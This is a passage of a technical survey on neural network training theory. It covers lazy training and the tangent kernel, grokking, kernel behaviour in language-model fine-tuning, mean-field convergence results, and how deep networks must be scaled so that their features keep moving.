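In 2019 Chizat and colleagues tested whether lazy training could explain the success of convolutional networks. They trained VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They multiplied the network's output by a scale factor α, trying values from 1, the ordinary setting, to 10⁷ in factors of ten. They subtracted the network's initial function so that the output started at zero, and they divided the loss by α², as in their theorems.

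Test accuracy fell substantially as α grew and then levelled off. The stability of activations was high at large α, which suggests the network had become nearly linear in its weights. Chizat and colleagues then tried to improve the lazy networks by widening them, multiplying the channels per layer by eight in VGG-11 and by seven in ResNet-18, a residual network. They trained the linearised versions with α = 10⁷ and checked that the average stability of activations was 100%.

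| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, standard training | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide VGG-11, standard training | 99.9% | 89.7% |
| Random features | not given | 84.2% |
| Hand-designed features | not given | 82.3% |
| Wide VGG-11, linearised | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet, linearised | 55.0% | 56.7% |

The linearised networks did much worse than the standard ones, and also worse than two earlier linear methods that do not learn features. Chizat and colleagues concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of networks on difficult, high-dimensional tasks. They accepted that sufficiently wide networks become lazy under the usual initialisation, but argued that the networks that perform well are far from that limit.

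The training accuracies complicate this conclusion. Linearised networks with far more weights than examples should be able to fit the training set, but these reached only 55% to 61% accuracy on it. Chizat and colleagues traced the problem to the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, which they computed for VGG-11 on 500 images. With ten outputs per image, there are 5,000 eigenvalues. The ten largest were about ten times as large as the next ones, and the rest fell off roughly in proportion to one over their rank. By that rule, the smallest would be thousands of times smaller than the largest, and the corresponding parts of the error would take thousands of times as long to decay. Images made of random pixels gave a similar pattern, so the cause seems to be the architecture rather than the photographs.

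The experiment therefore combines the effects of the lazy networks' fixed features and their incomplete training. Because these networks had not finished training, their test accuracy is not that of kernel regression with the same kernel. The result also shows that a convergence guarantee may be of little use in practice, since a network can converge exponentially at a rate set by the smallest eigenvalue and still have a training accuracy of 61% when training stops.

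### Better kernels

One way to separate these effects is to choose an architecture with a better-conditioned kernel. Chizat and colleagues cite another 2019 paper, by Arora, Du and co-workers, in which a linearised convolutional network with a specially designed architecture reached 77.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training images). That is almost 16 points better than the linearised VGG-11, so poor conditioning may account for a good part of the original gap.

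Later kernels did better. At the end of 2019, Li, Wang and co-workers reached 89% by averaging over small shifts of the image, preprocessing it with random patches and adding mirrored copies of the training images. Their best kernel corresponds to training only the last layer of an infinitely wide network, so it is not an NTK. In 2023, Adlam, Lee and co-workers reached 91.2%, then the record for a pure kernel method, by using augmentation to make the training set 20 times as large. This took a great deal of computation, because a kernel matrix for a million images has 10¹² entries.

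These kernels match the standard networks in the table, but trained networks had also improved, and wide residual networks had already reached about 96% in 2016. The kernels' accuracy shows that fixed features can classify these images fairly well if the kernel includes suitable assumptions about images. It is not evidence that ordinary networks train lazily, because two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

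Lazy training sometimes works better than feature learning. In 2020 Lee, Schoenholz and co-workers found that the kernels of infinitely wide networks performed better than finite fully connected networks but worse than finite convolutional ones. Geiger and co-workers varied the scale factor that year and found that their fully connected networks generally did better when lazy, while their convolutional networks did better when they learned features.

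Petrini and co-workers proposed an explanation in 2022. When a fully connected network learns features, it relies on fewer directions in the input, which makes its output less smooth. Relying on fewer directions helps if only a few matter. But an image's label rarely changes when the image is slightly deformed, so a smoother predictor does better on images. Small datasets can also favour kernels. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier experiments in which infinite-width kernels fell behind on standard tasks but did well with only hundreds of examples.

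### Changes during a single run

Comparing a network before and after training does not show when it changed. In 2020 Fort and co-workers tracked the tangent kernel during training, measuring the kernel distance and its rate of change. The kernel changed quickly during the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and much more slowly afterwards. Switching to linearised training after this early period gave results similar to ordinary training with a small learning rate. They proposed that the network learns features in a short first phase, then trains approximately lazily in a long second phase.

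If this were right, a convergence proof based on lazy training could start from the end of the first phase instead of from the random initialisation. Only the short first phase would need a different argument.

In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the second phase by training standard convolutional networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. For roughly the first 2,000 steps the kernel changed a lot, as Fort and co-workers had found. After that, the kernel distance between nearby steps was small but not negligible, and the distance between any two steps stayed below the same limit, however far apart they were. The distance from a fixed reference point in the second phase first rose and then stayed nearly constant. The kernel thus keeps moving but stays within a narrow range of directions, which Zhou and colleagues call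 the cone effect.

Gradient noise could produce the same pattern by making the kernel fluctuate around a fixed direction. To test whether the later changes matter, Zhou and colleagues trained networks normally up to some step, froze the kernel by switching to linearised training, and continued to step 10,000. Test accuracy was generally higher the later they switched, especially after step 2,000. The second phase therefore seems to improve the network in a way that linearised training does not, although the linearised model's slow convergence could also contribute to the difference.

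The kernel distance is insensitive to the small eigenvalues that the proofs depend on, so the cone effect does not show that the training loss must converge. Zhou and colleagues also report a case where the kernel kept changing throughout training without clear phases, a counterexample to both their own account and the two-phase hypothesis.

### Grokking

Some networks appear to start lazy and learn features late. In grokking, which Power and co-workers described in 2022, the training loss falls early but the test loss stays high for a long time before it also falls. A low training loss therefore doesn't show that the network predicts well on new examples.

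Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain the delay with a two-layer network whose output weights are fixed:

f(x) = (α/m) Σ σ(w_i·x), with σ(z) = z + εz²/2.

The target is ½(β·x)², where β is an unknown vector, and the inputs are Gaussian. The network's output depends only on the average weight vector w̄ and on M, the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ:

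f(x) = α w̄·x + (αε/2) xᵀMx.

It equals the target when w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε). At the start, w̄ is close to zero and M is close to the identity matrix, which scales every direction equally.

The initial tangent kernel has much larger eigenvalues for linear functions than for quadratic ones. A network that starts lazy therefore first fits the training labels mostly with a linear function. This reduces the training loss but raises the test loss, because the target has no linear part. Later the weights align with β, the linear part shrinks, and the test loss falls.

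The fixed kernel needs about d² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs only about d. Grokking is possible between these two numbers, which is roughly 100 to 10,000 examples when d = 100. With fewer examples the network never generalises, and with more the training and test losses fall together.

On this account, the scale factor α should control the delay, and experiments support this. In the toy model, a larger α lengthened the delay, and a small α removed it. Kumar and colleagues also eliminated grokking by lowering α on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and in a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. The transformer used cross-entropy and an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, so the effect of α is not limited to plain gradient descent on the squared loss.

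Another test kept the network and the inputs but replaced the labels with an eigenvector of the initial kernel. With the leading eigenvector as labels, the training and test losses fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th, it never generalised from the available data. Poor initial features can even improve the final result. In the toy model, a smaller ε made the initial kernel less suitable for the target but lowered the final test loss, because the network had to learn features.

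Earlier explanations attributed grokking to weight decay, a penalty that gradually shrinks the weights. Kumar and colleagues gave examples of networks that grokked without weight decay, while the norm of their weights rose. They argue that large initial weights favour grokking by making the network lazy. Lyu and co-workers proved in 2023 that certain networks with large initial weights and a small amount of weight decay go through a similar transition, staying near a kernel solution for a long time and then moving quickly to a solution with small weights. Weight decay can therefore cause the late change, even if it isn't always necessary.

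The lazy-to-rich account does not explain every case of grokking. Levi and co-workers showed in 2023 that linear models can also grok, yet a linear model's kernel is constant, so it cannot start learning features late in training. *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* instead describes grokking as an abrupt change to a state where the network's weights specialise to those of a teacher network. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict exactly how many examples or how much time the lazy-to-rich transition requires, and that the role of adaptive optimisers is poorly understood.

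The more recent *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also describes grokking as a transition from lazy to feature learning, but calls the causal role of the weight norm unclear. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) points out that a network that does not grok may have learned useful features early, stayed lazy, or learned features that do not generalise. Only the first is a good outcome, so eliminating grokking is not necessarily an improvement.

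### Fine-tuning language models

Fine-tuning takes a model trained on a large body of data and continues training it on a specific task. It is a natural candidate for lazy training because the model may need to change very little. The criterion κ is proportional to the distance between the initial outputs and the labels, so if the pretrained model already answers nearly correctly, κ can be small without a large scale factor.

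Malladi and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem. They assume that as the width grows, the pretrained model gets closer to solving the new task before any fine-tuning. Under further conditions on the architecture, they prove that fine-tuning follows the linearised model and the output's gradients stay approximately fixed. The assumption is plausible only if a suitable prompt turns the task into one the model was trained on during pretraining. For example, if "It was" and a blank are appended to a film review, the model can classify the review by filling in "great" or "terrible".

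They tested this on 14 language tasks with RoBERTa-base, a model with 125 million weights, using 16 or 64 training examples per label. A task had to meet three conditions to count as showing kernel behaviour:

- kernel regression with the tangent kernel at the pretrained weights reaches at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning;
- the linearised model achieves at least half of the improvement that fine-tuning does;
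- the kernel's entries change, on average, by less than twice their initial size.

Eight of the 14 tasks met these conditions consistently. On film-review sentiment with 64 examples per label, the kernel scored 89.2% and fine-tuning 89.7%. On sorting questions by type, where the prompt was just a colon, the kernel scored 77.8% and fine-tuning 93.2%. On some tasks, removing the prompt widened the gap between the two methods from 3 points to as much as 16.

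Malladi and colleagues chose generous thresholds by hand. A kernel can double in size and still pass, and so can a linearised model that misses almost half of the improvement. Good kernel performance does not guarantee lazy training. The kernel did well on a news-classification task, but fine-tuning with Adam, a common adaptive optimiser, did not show kernel behaviour. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best learning rate was too large for kernel behaviour.

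Simon and colleagues cite this work and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland as evidence that language models fine-tune in a nearly linearised regime. Ren and Sutherland's evidence is for a weaker property. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they found that the relative influence of one training example on the model's other outputs stays roughly stable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that includes their paper, also describes the kernel as relatively stable and illustrates this with handwritten digits. Relative influences can stay stable even if the kernel's overall size changes, so their stability does not imply that the model follows its linearised version.

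In newer tests on larger models, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, compared the tangent kernel before and during the fine-tuning of four language models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. The cosine similarity was above 0.99 in most cases, but in one run, for example, it was 0.959 after the first epoch and rose to 0.999 by the second. It was at least 0.985 when they trained all the weights, and with one model it stayed near 0.998 or above for 50 epochs.

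Wang and colleagues report that the kernel's size does change. They prove that training then behaves like training with the initial kernel at a varying speed, plus an error term. For a cosine similarity of 0.99, their bound on the error is about 14% of the kernel's norm. If one eigenvalue dominates, this bound is small compared with that eigenvalue, but it can be far larger than the others. In the digit kernel of Jacot and colleagues, the second eigenvalue was only 2.4% of the first. The measurements are therefore evidence that the kernel is stable in its dominant directions, but whether it is stable in the others remains uncertain.

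A direct comparison with the linearised model gives a less favourable picture. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix and trains a small correction to it. They added a penalty ½λ‖w − w₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights and varied its strength λ. They then compared the fine-tuned and linearised models' predictions using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree.

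| Penalty λ | Distance moved, sentiment task | KL divergence, sentiment task | Accuracy, sentiment task | KL divergence, grammar task | Accuracy, grammar task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 0.54 | 91.6% | 0.21 | 79.7% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 0.58 | 92.4% | 0.16 | 80.2% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 92.8% | 0.18 | 80.2% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 91.2% | 0.14 | 79.6% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 89.3% | 0.11 | 74.6% |

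Without a penalty, the divergence on the sentiment task was 0.54. If this is an average per example in natural logarithms, it is roughly the divergence between predictions of 96% and 50%. Strong penalties brought the two models closer together, and λ = 10 barely reduced accuracy. But on the sentiment task, raising λ from 0 to 0.1 slightly increased the divergence, even though it reduced the distance the weights moved by more than a third, so weight movement was a poor guide to linearity in that range.

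Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is not automatically lazy, but that a penalty can make it lazier. With the penalty, their bound on how far the weights move stays finite however long training lasts. Their bound on the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned model and its linearization still grows in proportion to training time, so it doesn't guarantee that the two agree after long training.

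These results do not directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues, who used larger models and a measure that ignores the kernel's size. Wider models should be closer to linear, and *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable when a wide enough network, which may include transformer layers, starts from pretrained weights. *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026) also relies on a kernel regime for its theory of fine-tuning and includes a laziness check on LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights. A stronger test would compare large fine-tuned models with their linearised versions on new examples after training.

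Pretraining differs from fine-tuning because it starts from random weights, whose outputs are far from the labels. None of these fine-tuning studies tracked the kernel during pretraining, but the quality of the kernels suggests that pretraining changes them considerably. Malladi and colleagues cite an earlier study of image recognition in which kernel regression at the pretrained weights came within 6 points of fine-tuning. At random weights, the linearised VGG-11 fell 28 points short of standard training, although the comparison is imperfect because the linearised model was poorly conditioned. Malladi and colleagues' theorem assumes that a sufficiently wide pretrained model already solves the task, so it does not explain how pretraining produces such a model.

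## What is guaranteed for two-layer networks whose features move?

The proofs for lazy networks do not cover training in which the tangent kernel changes substantially. For networks with one hidden layer, another approach allows every neuron to move far from its starting point. It describes the network by the distribution of its neurons instead of a list of weights, and the loss is convex in that distribution. Chizat and Bach's theorem uses this approach, but it does not establish whether training converges, how fast, or how wide the network must be. Later work has answered some of these questions under further assumptions.

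### From neurons to distributions

Under mean-field scaling, the output of a two-layer network is an average over its neurons,

f(x) = (1/m) Σ φ(θ_i, x), with φ(θ, x) = a σ(w·x),

where θ = (a, w) contains the output weight and the input weights of one neuron. To change this average by a fixed amount, a typical neuron has to move by an amount that does not shrink with the width, whereas under NTK scaling tiny movements are enough.

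The network's output is an average over its neurons, so it depends only on the distribution of their weights. An infinitely wide network is a probability distribution μ over neurons, and its output is f_μ(x) = ∫ φ(θ, x) dμ(θ). This output is linear in μ, so if half of the neurons come from one distribution and half from another, the output is the average of the two distributions' outputs. Since the squared loss is convex in the output, it is also convex in μ.

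Convexity in the distribution of neurons differs from convexity in the weights. In the two-weight network, where φ = ab and the label is 1, averaging the weights of the minima (1, 1) and (−1, −1) gives the saddle at the origin. But a network with half of its neurons at each minimum outputs 1, so its loss is still zero.

Four groups studied this limit independently in 2018: Mei, Montanari and Nguyen; Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden; Sirignano and Spiliopoulos; and Chizat and Bach. The first three mainly studied how closely stochastic gradient descent follows the limit, while Chizat and Bach studied what the limiting dynamics converge to.

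### Training as transport

Let r_i be the residuals of the network μ, and define

g_μ(θ) = Σ r_i φ(θ, x_i).

This is the rate at which the training loss changes when we add a small mass of neurons with weights θ. (For the expected loss, an average over the data distribution replaces the sum.) The gradient of the loss with respect to one neuron's weights is ∇g_μ(θ)/m. Theorists speed up time by a factor of m to compensate, so each neuron moves with velocity −∇g_μ(θ), and the distribution obeys

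∂μ/∂t = ∇·(μ ∇g_μ).

Neurons therefore flow downhill on a landscape that changes as they move, and none appear or disappear. This motion is called a Wasserstein gradient flow. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest root-mean-square distance that neurons can travel to turn one into the other. The flow follows the path of steepest descent when step length is measured by this distance. A finite network follows the same equation, with μ concentrated on m points.

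Training can only transport neurons; it cannot remove them from one place and add them in another. If it could, convexity in μ would be enough to prove convergence, but the loss is not convex along transport paths. In the two-weight example, moving all neurons in a straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) takes them through (0, 0), so the loss rises from 0 to ½ and then falls back to 0. Chizat, Colombo and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Convergence of Wasserstein Gradient Flows of Kernel Mean Discrepancies*, identify this lack of convexity as the main obstacle to proving convergence.

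The flow stops when ∇g_μ is zero wherever there are neurons. For a global minimum, g_μ must also be non-negative everywhere else, because otherwise adding neurons at some unoccupied point would lower the loss. If all neurons start with the same weights, they stay together, and the infinitely wide network can do no better than a single neuron. The spurious minima that Safran and Shamir found in small networks are also stationary points of the infinite network when its neurons are divided equally among the positions of the small network's neurons.

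### Why the limit must be optimal

Chizat and Bach give conditions under which the flow cannot end at such a point. Their theorem for ReLU-like neurons has four main premises:

- The loss is a smooth, convex function of the network's outputs, as the squared loss is.
- The neurons are homogeneous, which means that multiplying all the weights of a neuron by c > 0 multiplies its contribution by c².
- The initial distribution covers every direction. More exactly, it lies in a bounded region, and there are two spheres around the origin such that every continuous path from one to the other meets its support.
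- The flow converges to some limit in the Wasserstein distance.

The limit is then a global minimum of the loss. The theorem also requires a technical smoothness condition on g_μ, which Chizat and Bach think excludes only artificial cases.

Neurons spread over a whole sphere cover every direction, which a finite number of neurons cannot do if each has at least two weights. Homogeneity matters because lengthening a neuron has the same effect as adding neurons in the same direction. Training can therefore lengthen existing neurons instead of creating new ones, provided that some already point in that direction.

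The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that the flow converges to a distribution μ that is not optimal. Then g_μ is negative somewhere, and by homogeneity it is negative along the whole ray through that point. Let A be the set of directions in which g_μ is at most −η on the unit sphere, for a suitable small η > 0. Once the flow is close to its limit, the following holds:

- Neurons in A stay in A, because they move downhill and the landscape slopes inwards at the edge of A.
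- They grow exponentially. Homogeneity gives θ·∇g = 2g, so a neuron's length increases at a rate of at least η times the length.
- A always contains neurons. The flow moves neighbouring neurons together and cannot tear a hole in the distribution, so it still covers every direction at any finite time.

A positive fraction of the neurons would therefore grow without limit, which contradicts convergence.

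The two-weight example shows this growth. A single neuron that starts with b = −a converges to the saddle at the origin. Suppose instead infinitely many neurons start evenly spread over a circle of radius 0.1. The average of ab is zero, so the residual is −1, and every neuron's component along (1, 1) grows while its component along (1, −1) shrinks, until the output reaches 1. By then the flow has multiplied the growing components by about 20 and divided the others by about 20, so nearly all the neurons point along (1, 1) or (−1, −1).

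The theorem does not apply directly to ordinary ReLU networks, because the ReLU's kink at zero makes the gradient discontinuous and the gradient flow ill-defined. Chizat and Bach avoid this problem by replacing each weight θ with its signed square, θ|θ|, and fixing the sign of each neuron's output. A separate version covers bounded activations such as the sigmoid, where a neuron's contribution scales only with its output weight.

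*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the argument to non-homogeneous neurons. Every neuron's contribution is linear in its output weight a, so a² changes at the rate −2g_μ(θ). If neurons stay in a region where g_μ remains below −η, their a² grows by at least 2ηt, and the limit is again impossible. The difficulty is finding such a region for every non-optimal distribution. The paper does this, under various conditions, for GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of the ReLU, and also treats a single attention layer (the part of a transformer that combines information from different positions) with infinitely many heads. The initial distribution can be Gaussian, as is common in practice. The paper also corrects the proof of one of Chizat and Bach's propositions about bounded activations, which needed an extra assumption.

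One of their results for GELU and SiLU requires inputs with a continuous density, so it applies to the expected loss and does not directly cover a finite training set. Another result allows finite datasets but requires g_μ to have a particular shape at each non-optimal distribution, which is hard to check in advance.

### Does the flow converge, and how fast?

All these theorems assume that the flow converges. Chizat and Bach thought it probably would if the weights stay bounded, but they could not prove this under interesting assumptions. The flow does not converge for the logistic loss without a weight penalty if the network can classify every training example correctly, because no finite weights minimise that loss.

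For the squared loss, Chizat, Colombo and colleagues proved the first convergence rates for infinitely wide ReLU networks without noise. The expected loss falls as a power of time if the network starts close enough to the optimum. They first study a simpler model on a torus, which shows why the rate is not exponential. When the target distribution is uniform, the part of the error with frequency k decays at a rate proportional to k^{−(2s−2)}, where s > 1 depends on how smoothly neurons interact. For s = 2, an error of frequency 10 takes 100 times as long to decay as one of frequency 1. No single exponential rate covers all frequencies, so the overall speed depends on how much of the error is at high frequencies, which depends on the smoothness of the initial and target distributions.

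They suspect that such a clean result may require a good initialisation, because of the spurious minima Safran and Shamir found. The theorem therefore covers the end of training but does not show how a randomly initialised network gets near the optimum.

### How many neurons track the limit?

Chizat and Bach's theorem implies that the loss of a finite network approaches the minimum as both its width and the training time go to infinity. In their experiments, modest widths were enough. With two-dimensional inputs and a teacher of 4 ReLU neurons, students with 10 and 100 neurons succeeded, but one with 5 failed.

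To bound the required width, theorists compare each neuron of the finite network with a copy that starts with the same weights but moves as it would in the infinite network. The copies are independent samples from μ, so the squared difference between their average output and the infinite network's output is of order 1/m. The proof must then bound the distance between the neurons and their copies. When the neurons stay close to their independent copies, probabilists call this propagation of chaos.

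The standard bound, Grönwall's inequality, assumes the worst case, in which the landscape amplifies every small difference at a constant rate L. The squared error is then at most of order e^{Lt}/m, up to factors that depend on the dimension. With L = 1, e^{Lt} is about 22,000 at t = 10 and 10⁴³ at t = 100. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025), in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*, point out that under this bound, a width polynomial in the input dimension d is enough only if training takes a time of order log d or less. Many targets take longer to learn because training must first leave a saddle.

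### Adding noise

One remedy, called mean-field Langevin dynamics, is to add Gaussian noise to every neuron's movement, together with a penalty ½λ|θ|² that keeps the weights from drifting far from zero. The noise spreads neurons over the whole weight space, so no region is left unoccupied. Mei, Montanari and Nguyen used noise in 2018 to prove convergence to an approximate minimum.

With noise of strength τ, the flow minimises

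G(μ) = loss + average penalty + τ ∫ μ log μ,

where the last term penalises concentrated distributions. The proof of a rate resembles the argument from the PL inequality. Let μ̂ be the distribution proportional to exp(−(g_μ(θ) + ½λ|θ|²)/τ), which the neurons would approach if the landscape stopped changing. G falls at the rate

τ² ∫ |∇ log(μ/μ̂)|² dμ.

Suppose that μ̂ satisfies a logarithmic Sobolev inequality with constant α > 0, which means that this integral is at least 2α times the KL divergence from μ̂ to μ. Convexity of the loss in μ implies that τ times the same divergence is at least G(μ) − G*, where G* is the minimum. Combining the two gives

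d(G − G*)/dt ≤ −2ατ (G − G*),

so the gap decays at least as fast as e^{−2ατt}, from any starting distribution with finite G. Chizat and, separately, Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki published this kind of exponential rate in 2022. Finite networks also track the noisy limit well. Glasgow and Bruna (2026), in *Uniform-in-Time Weak Propagation-of-Chaos in Shallow Neural Networks*, cite a result in which the error from using m neurons stays of order 1/m at all times.

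The difficulty is that α may be very small. The noise keeps the network away from the lowest possible loss, so a small final loss requires a small τ. But if g_μ varies by up to B over the weight space, the standard lower bound on α contains the factor e^{−B/τ}. For B = 1, this factor is about 1/22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 1/500,000,000 at τ = 0.05. The guarantee may therefore need exponentially many steps, even though it no longer needs exponentially many neurons. This criticism appears both in Glasgow and colleagues and in Glasgow and Bruna.

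### Long training without noise

Glasgow and colleagues showed in 2025 that a polynomial number of neurons can track the noiseless limit for much longer than Grönwall's inequality suggests. They study networks whose neurons stay on the unit sphere and whose output weights are fixed. Their main application is a target that is a single neuron with the same activation as the network. If the lowest-degree part of this target has degree p ≥ 4, training takes time of order d^{p/2}, or 10,000 for d = 100 and p = 4. They prove that the network still reaches a small expected loss when its width and the number of training examples are both polynomial in d, with an exponent proportional to p.

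The proof replaces the constant rate L with the actual rate at which the landscape amplifies a small error in each neuron's position. For these targets, that rate is at most a constant times the neuron's speed. A neuron that stays near a saddle for a long time moves slowly, so its error hardly grows there. The general theorem also requires the landscape to be strongly convex near each teacher neuron, so it does not cover targets made of a continuous range of neurons.

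Glasgow and Bruna removed that requirement in 2026 and obtained a bound that holds for all time. They use the fact that g_μ is built from the residuals, so it flattens as the network fits the target. If ℓ(t) is the expected loss of the infinite network above its minimum, the landscape amplifies errors at a rate of at most C√ℓ(t) for some constant C. The total amplification is then at most

exp(C ∫ √ℓ(t) dt),

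which stays finite if the loss falls faster than 1/t².

Small errors in the weights can still build up, because the randomness of the finite sample keeps pushing neurons away from their twins. But the interaction between neurons damps any combined error that changes the output. The weights may drift in directions that hardly affect the output, so Glasgow and Bruna compare the two networks' outputs instead of their weights.

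If the loss falls like t^{−c} with c > 2, the squared difference between the outputs is at most of order m^{−c/6} for c up to 6, and of order 1/m for faster rates. Ignoring constants and the dependence on d, this bound is 0.01 at 10,000 neurons for c = 3 and at 100 neurons for c = 6. The theorem also covers a finite training set and finite steps. So if the infinite network's loss falls fast enough, ordinary gradient descent reaches expected loss ε with a number of neurons, examples and steps polynomial in d and 1/ε.

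The required rate is a strong assumption. The integral of √ℓ appears in an exponent, so it can be at most of order log d if the width is to stay polynomial. The integral would exceed this limit if training stayed near a saddle for a time polynomial in d, so the 2026 theorem does not replace the one from 2025. The assumption must also fail for some targets, because gradient descent cannot learn some one-hidden-layer targets in polynomial time.

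The assumption is plausible for smooth targets. With two-dimensional inputs, the local rate of Chizat, Colombo and colleagues is t^{−(k+1)}, where k measures the smoothness of the target distribution of neurons. For k = 1 this is t^{−2}, which is just too slow for the integral to converge. Glasgow and Bruna trained networks of 32,768 neurons to approximate infinite width. In two dimensions, their integral also kept growing for k = 1 but levelled off for smoother targets. In 128 dimensions, it levelled off for every target they tried. These runs stopped at time 512 and used ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover. Glasgow and Bruna also note that many practical tasks converge more slowly than t^{−2}, and whether the bound extends to them is open.

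### Neurons of unequal scale

None of the noiseless mean-field theorems above proves that an ordinary network started at random reaches zero loss on an arbitrary training set. Petit and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and co-workers that the training loss converges exponentially under mean-field scaling, but the proof assumes linearly independent inputs. This requires n ≤ d, in which case a linear model can already fit any labels.

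Caron, Ayed and colleagues (2025), in *Over-parameterised Shallow Neural Networks with Asymmetrical Node Scaling*, obtain both convergence and feature learning by giving neurons different scales. Apart from a normalisation of the inputs, their network is

f(x) = Σ √s_j a_j σ(w_j·x), with s_j = γ/m + (1 − γ) q_j,

where the q_j are fixed non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The output weights a_j are random signs that stay fixed, and training changes only the hidden layer. With γ = 1, all neurons have equal scale and the network has NTK scaling. With γ < 1, some neurons keep a large scale however wide the network becomes.

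The tangent kernel splits into two parts, K = K₁ + K₂, where K₁ comes from the equal shares γ/m and K₂ from the unequal ones. Neuron j moves a distance of at most order √s_j, so neurons with a large scale may move far. But K₁ gives every neuron the same weight, and the average of √s_j over all neurons is at most 1/√m. K₁ is therefore nearly constant in a wide network, and its smallest eigenvalue stays above γλ₀/4, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel. K₂ can change a great deal, but it has no negative eigenvalues, so it can't lower the smallest eigenvalue of the sum. The residual equation then gives

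ℓ(t) ≤ e^{−γλ₀t/2} ℓ(0).

For a smooth σ, the proof requires a width of order n⁴/(λ₀⁴γ²). With n = 1000, λ₀ = ¼ and γ = ½, that is about 10¹⁵ neurons, ignoring constant factors. Caron and colleagues also prove that the network learns features, by their definition, exactly when γ < 1. A smaller γ lets the features move more but weakens the guarantee, which disappears at γ = 0.

The convergence still comes from the lazy part of the network, and a few neurons can do most of the feature learning. If q_j is proportional to 1/j², the first ten neurons account for 94% of the unequal shares at any large width. The theorem also covers random labels, so it does not show that the features that move help prediction. In experiments, Caron and colleagues found that unequal scales helped when they removed neurons after training or reused the learned features on another task.

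## How must a deep network be scaled so that its features keep moving as it grows?

In a two-layer network, dividing the output by the width m rather than √m keeps the neurons moving at any width. A deeper network also has middle layers, each with m² weights connecting m neurons to m others. Every layer has its own initial weight size and learning rate, and only a few combinations of these keep the features moving without making the activations explode as the network grows.

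### Why 1/m fails in deep networks

If we extend mean-field scaling in the obvious way, dividing by m in every layer after the first, the signal at initialization shrinks at each of those layers. Suppose the weights start as independent standard Gaussians and σ is the ReLU. A neuron in the second hidden layer then receives 1/m times a sum of m terms with random signs. The sum is of order √m, so the activation is of order 1/√m, and each further layer shrinks the signal by another factor of √m. With four layers of weights and m = 10,000, the activations in the three hidden layers are about 1, 1/100 and 1/10,000, and the output is about one millionth.

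In a two-layer network of width m, the derivative of the output with respect to a hidden activation is of order 1/m, and mean-field scaling compensates for this with a learning rate of order m. In a deep network, each middle layer between a neuron and the output reduces the derivative by a further factor of √m, and the usual mean-field learning rates do not compensate for this further reduction.

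A network with three layers of weights can still learn. Its middle layer takes in activations of order 1 and has only the output layer above it, so the first gradient step moves its neurons by an amount of order 1. With four or more layers, every layer has either vanishing activations below it or vanishing gradients above it. *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud, 2021) proves that, in the limit of infinite width, such a network starts at a stationary point and its output stays at zero at every training step. The proof assumes a smooth σ with σ(0) = 0, and the paper's experiments suggest that the result also holds for ReLU.

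Larger learning rates help only if they are reduced after the first step. For a four-layer ReLU network, Hajjar and colleagues calculate that the first step needs a rate of order m² in the first and last layers and m^{2.5} in the middle layers. That step makes the weights much larger, so the same rates would make the activations explode at the second step. From then on, the rates must be of order m in the first and last layers and m² in the middle layers. At m = 10,000, the rates fall by a factor of 10,000 in the first and last layers and 100 in the middle layers.

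Another remedy is to draw the initial weights from a distribution with a nonzero mean, so that the sums no longer cancel, but then all neurons in a layer receive nearly the same sum. Nguyen and Pham (2020), in *A Rigorous Framework for the Mean Field Limit of Multilayer Neural Networks*, prove that, at least in common architectures with four or more layers, if the initial weights are independent and identically distributed, all the weights in a middle layer shift by the same amount during training. A layer with m² weights then behaves as if it had a single trainable parameter. Nguyen and Pham avoid this by correlating the initial weights in a special way that practitioners do not use.

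### A count for two layers

In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) wrote each layer's initial weight size and learning rate as powers of the width m and worked out which powers lead to which behaviour as m goes to infinity.

The two-layer case shows what matters. Let f(x) = Σ v_i σ(u_i x), where the input x and the label are numbers of order 1. The input weights u_i start at order 1, and the output weights v_i start with random signs and a size of order m^{−s}. Suppose the residual is also of order 1. Then one step of gradient descent with learning rate η_u on the input weights has two effects:

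- Each u_i changes by an amount proportional to η_u v_i, which is of order η_u m^{−s}.
- The resulting change in the output is proportional to η_u v_i² for each neuron. These terms all have the same sign, so together they change the output by order η_u m^{1−2s}.

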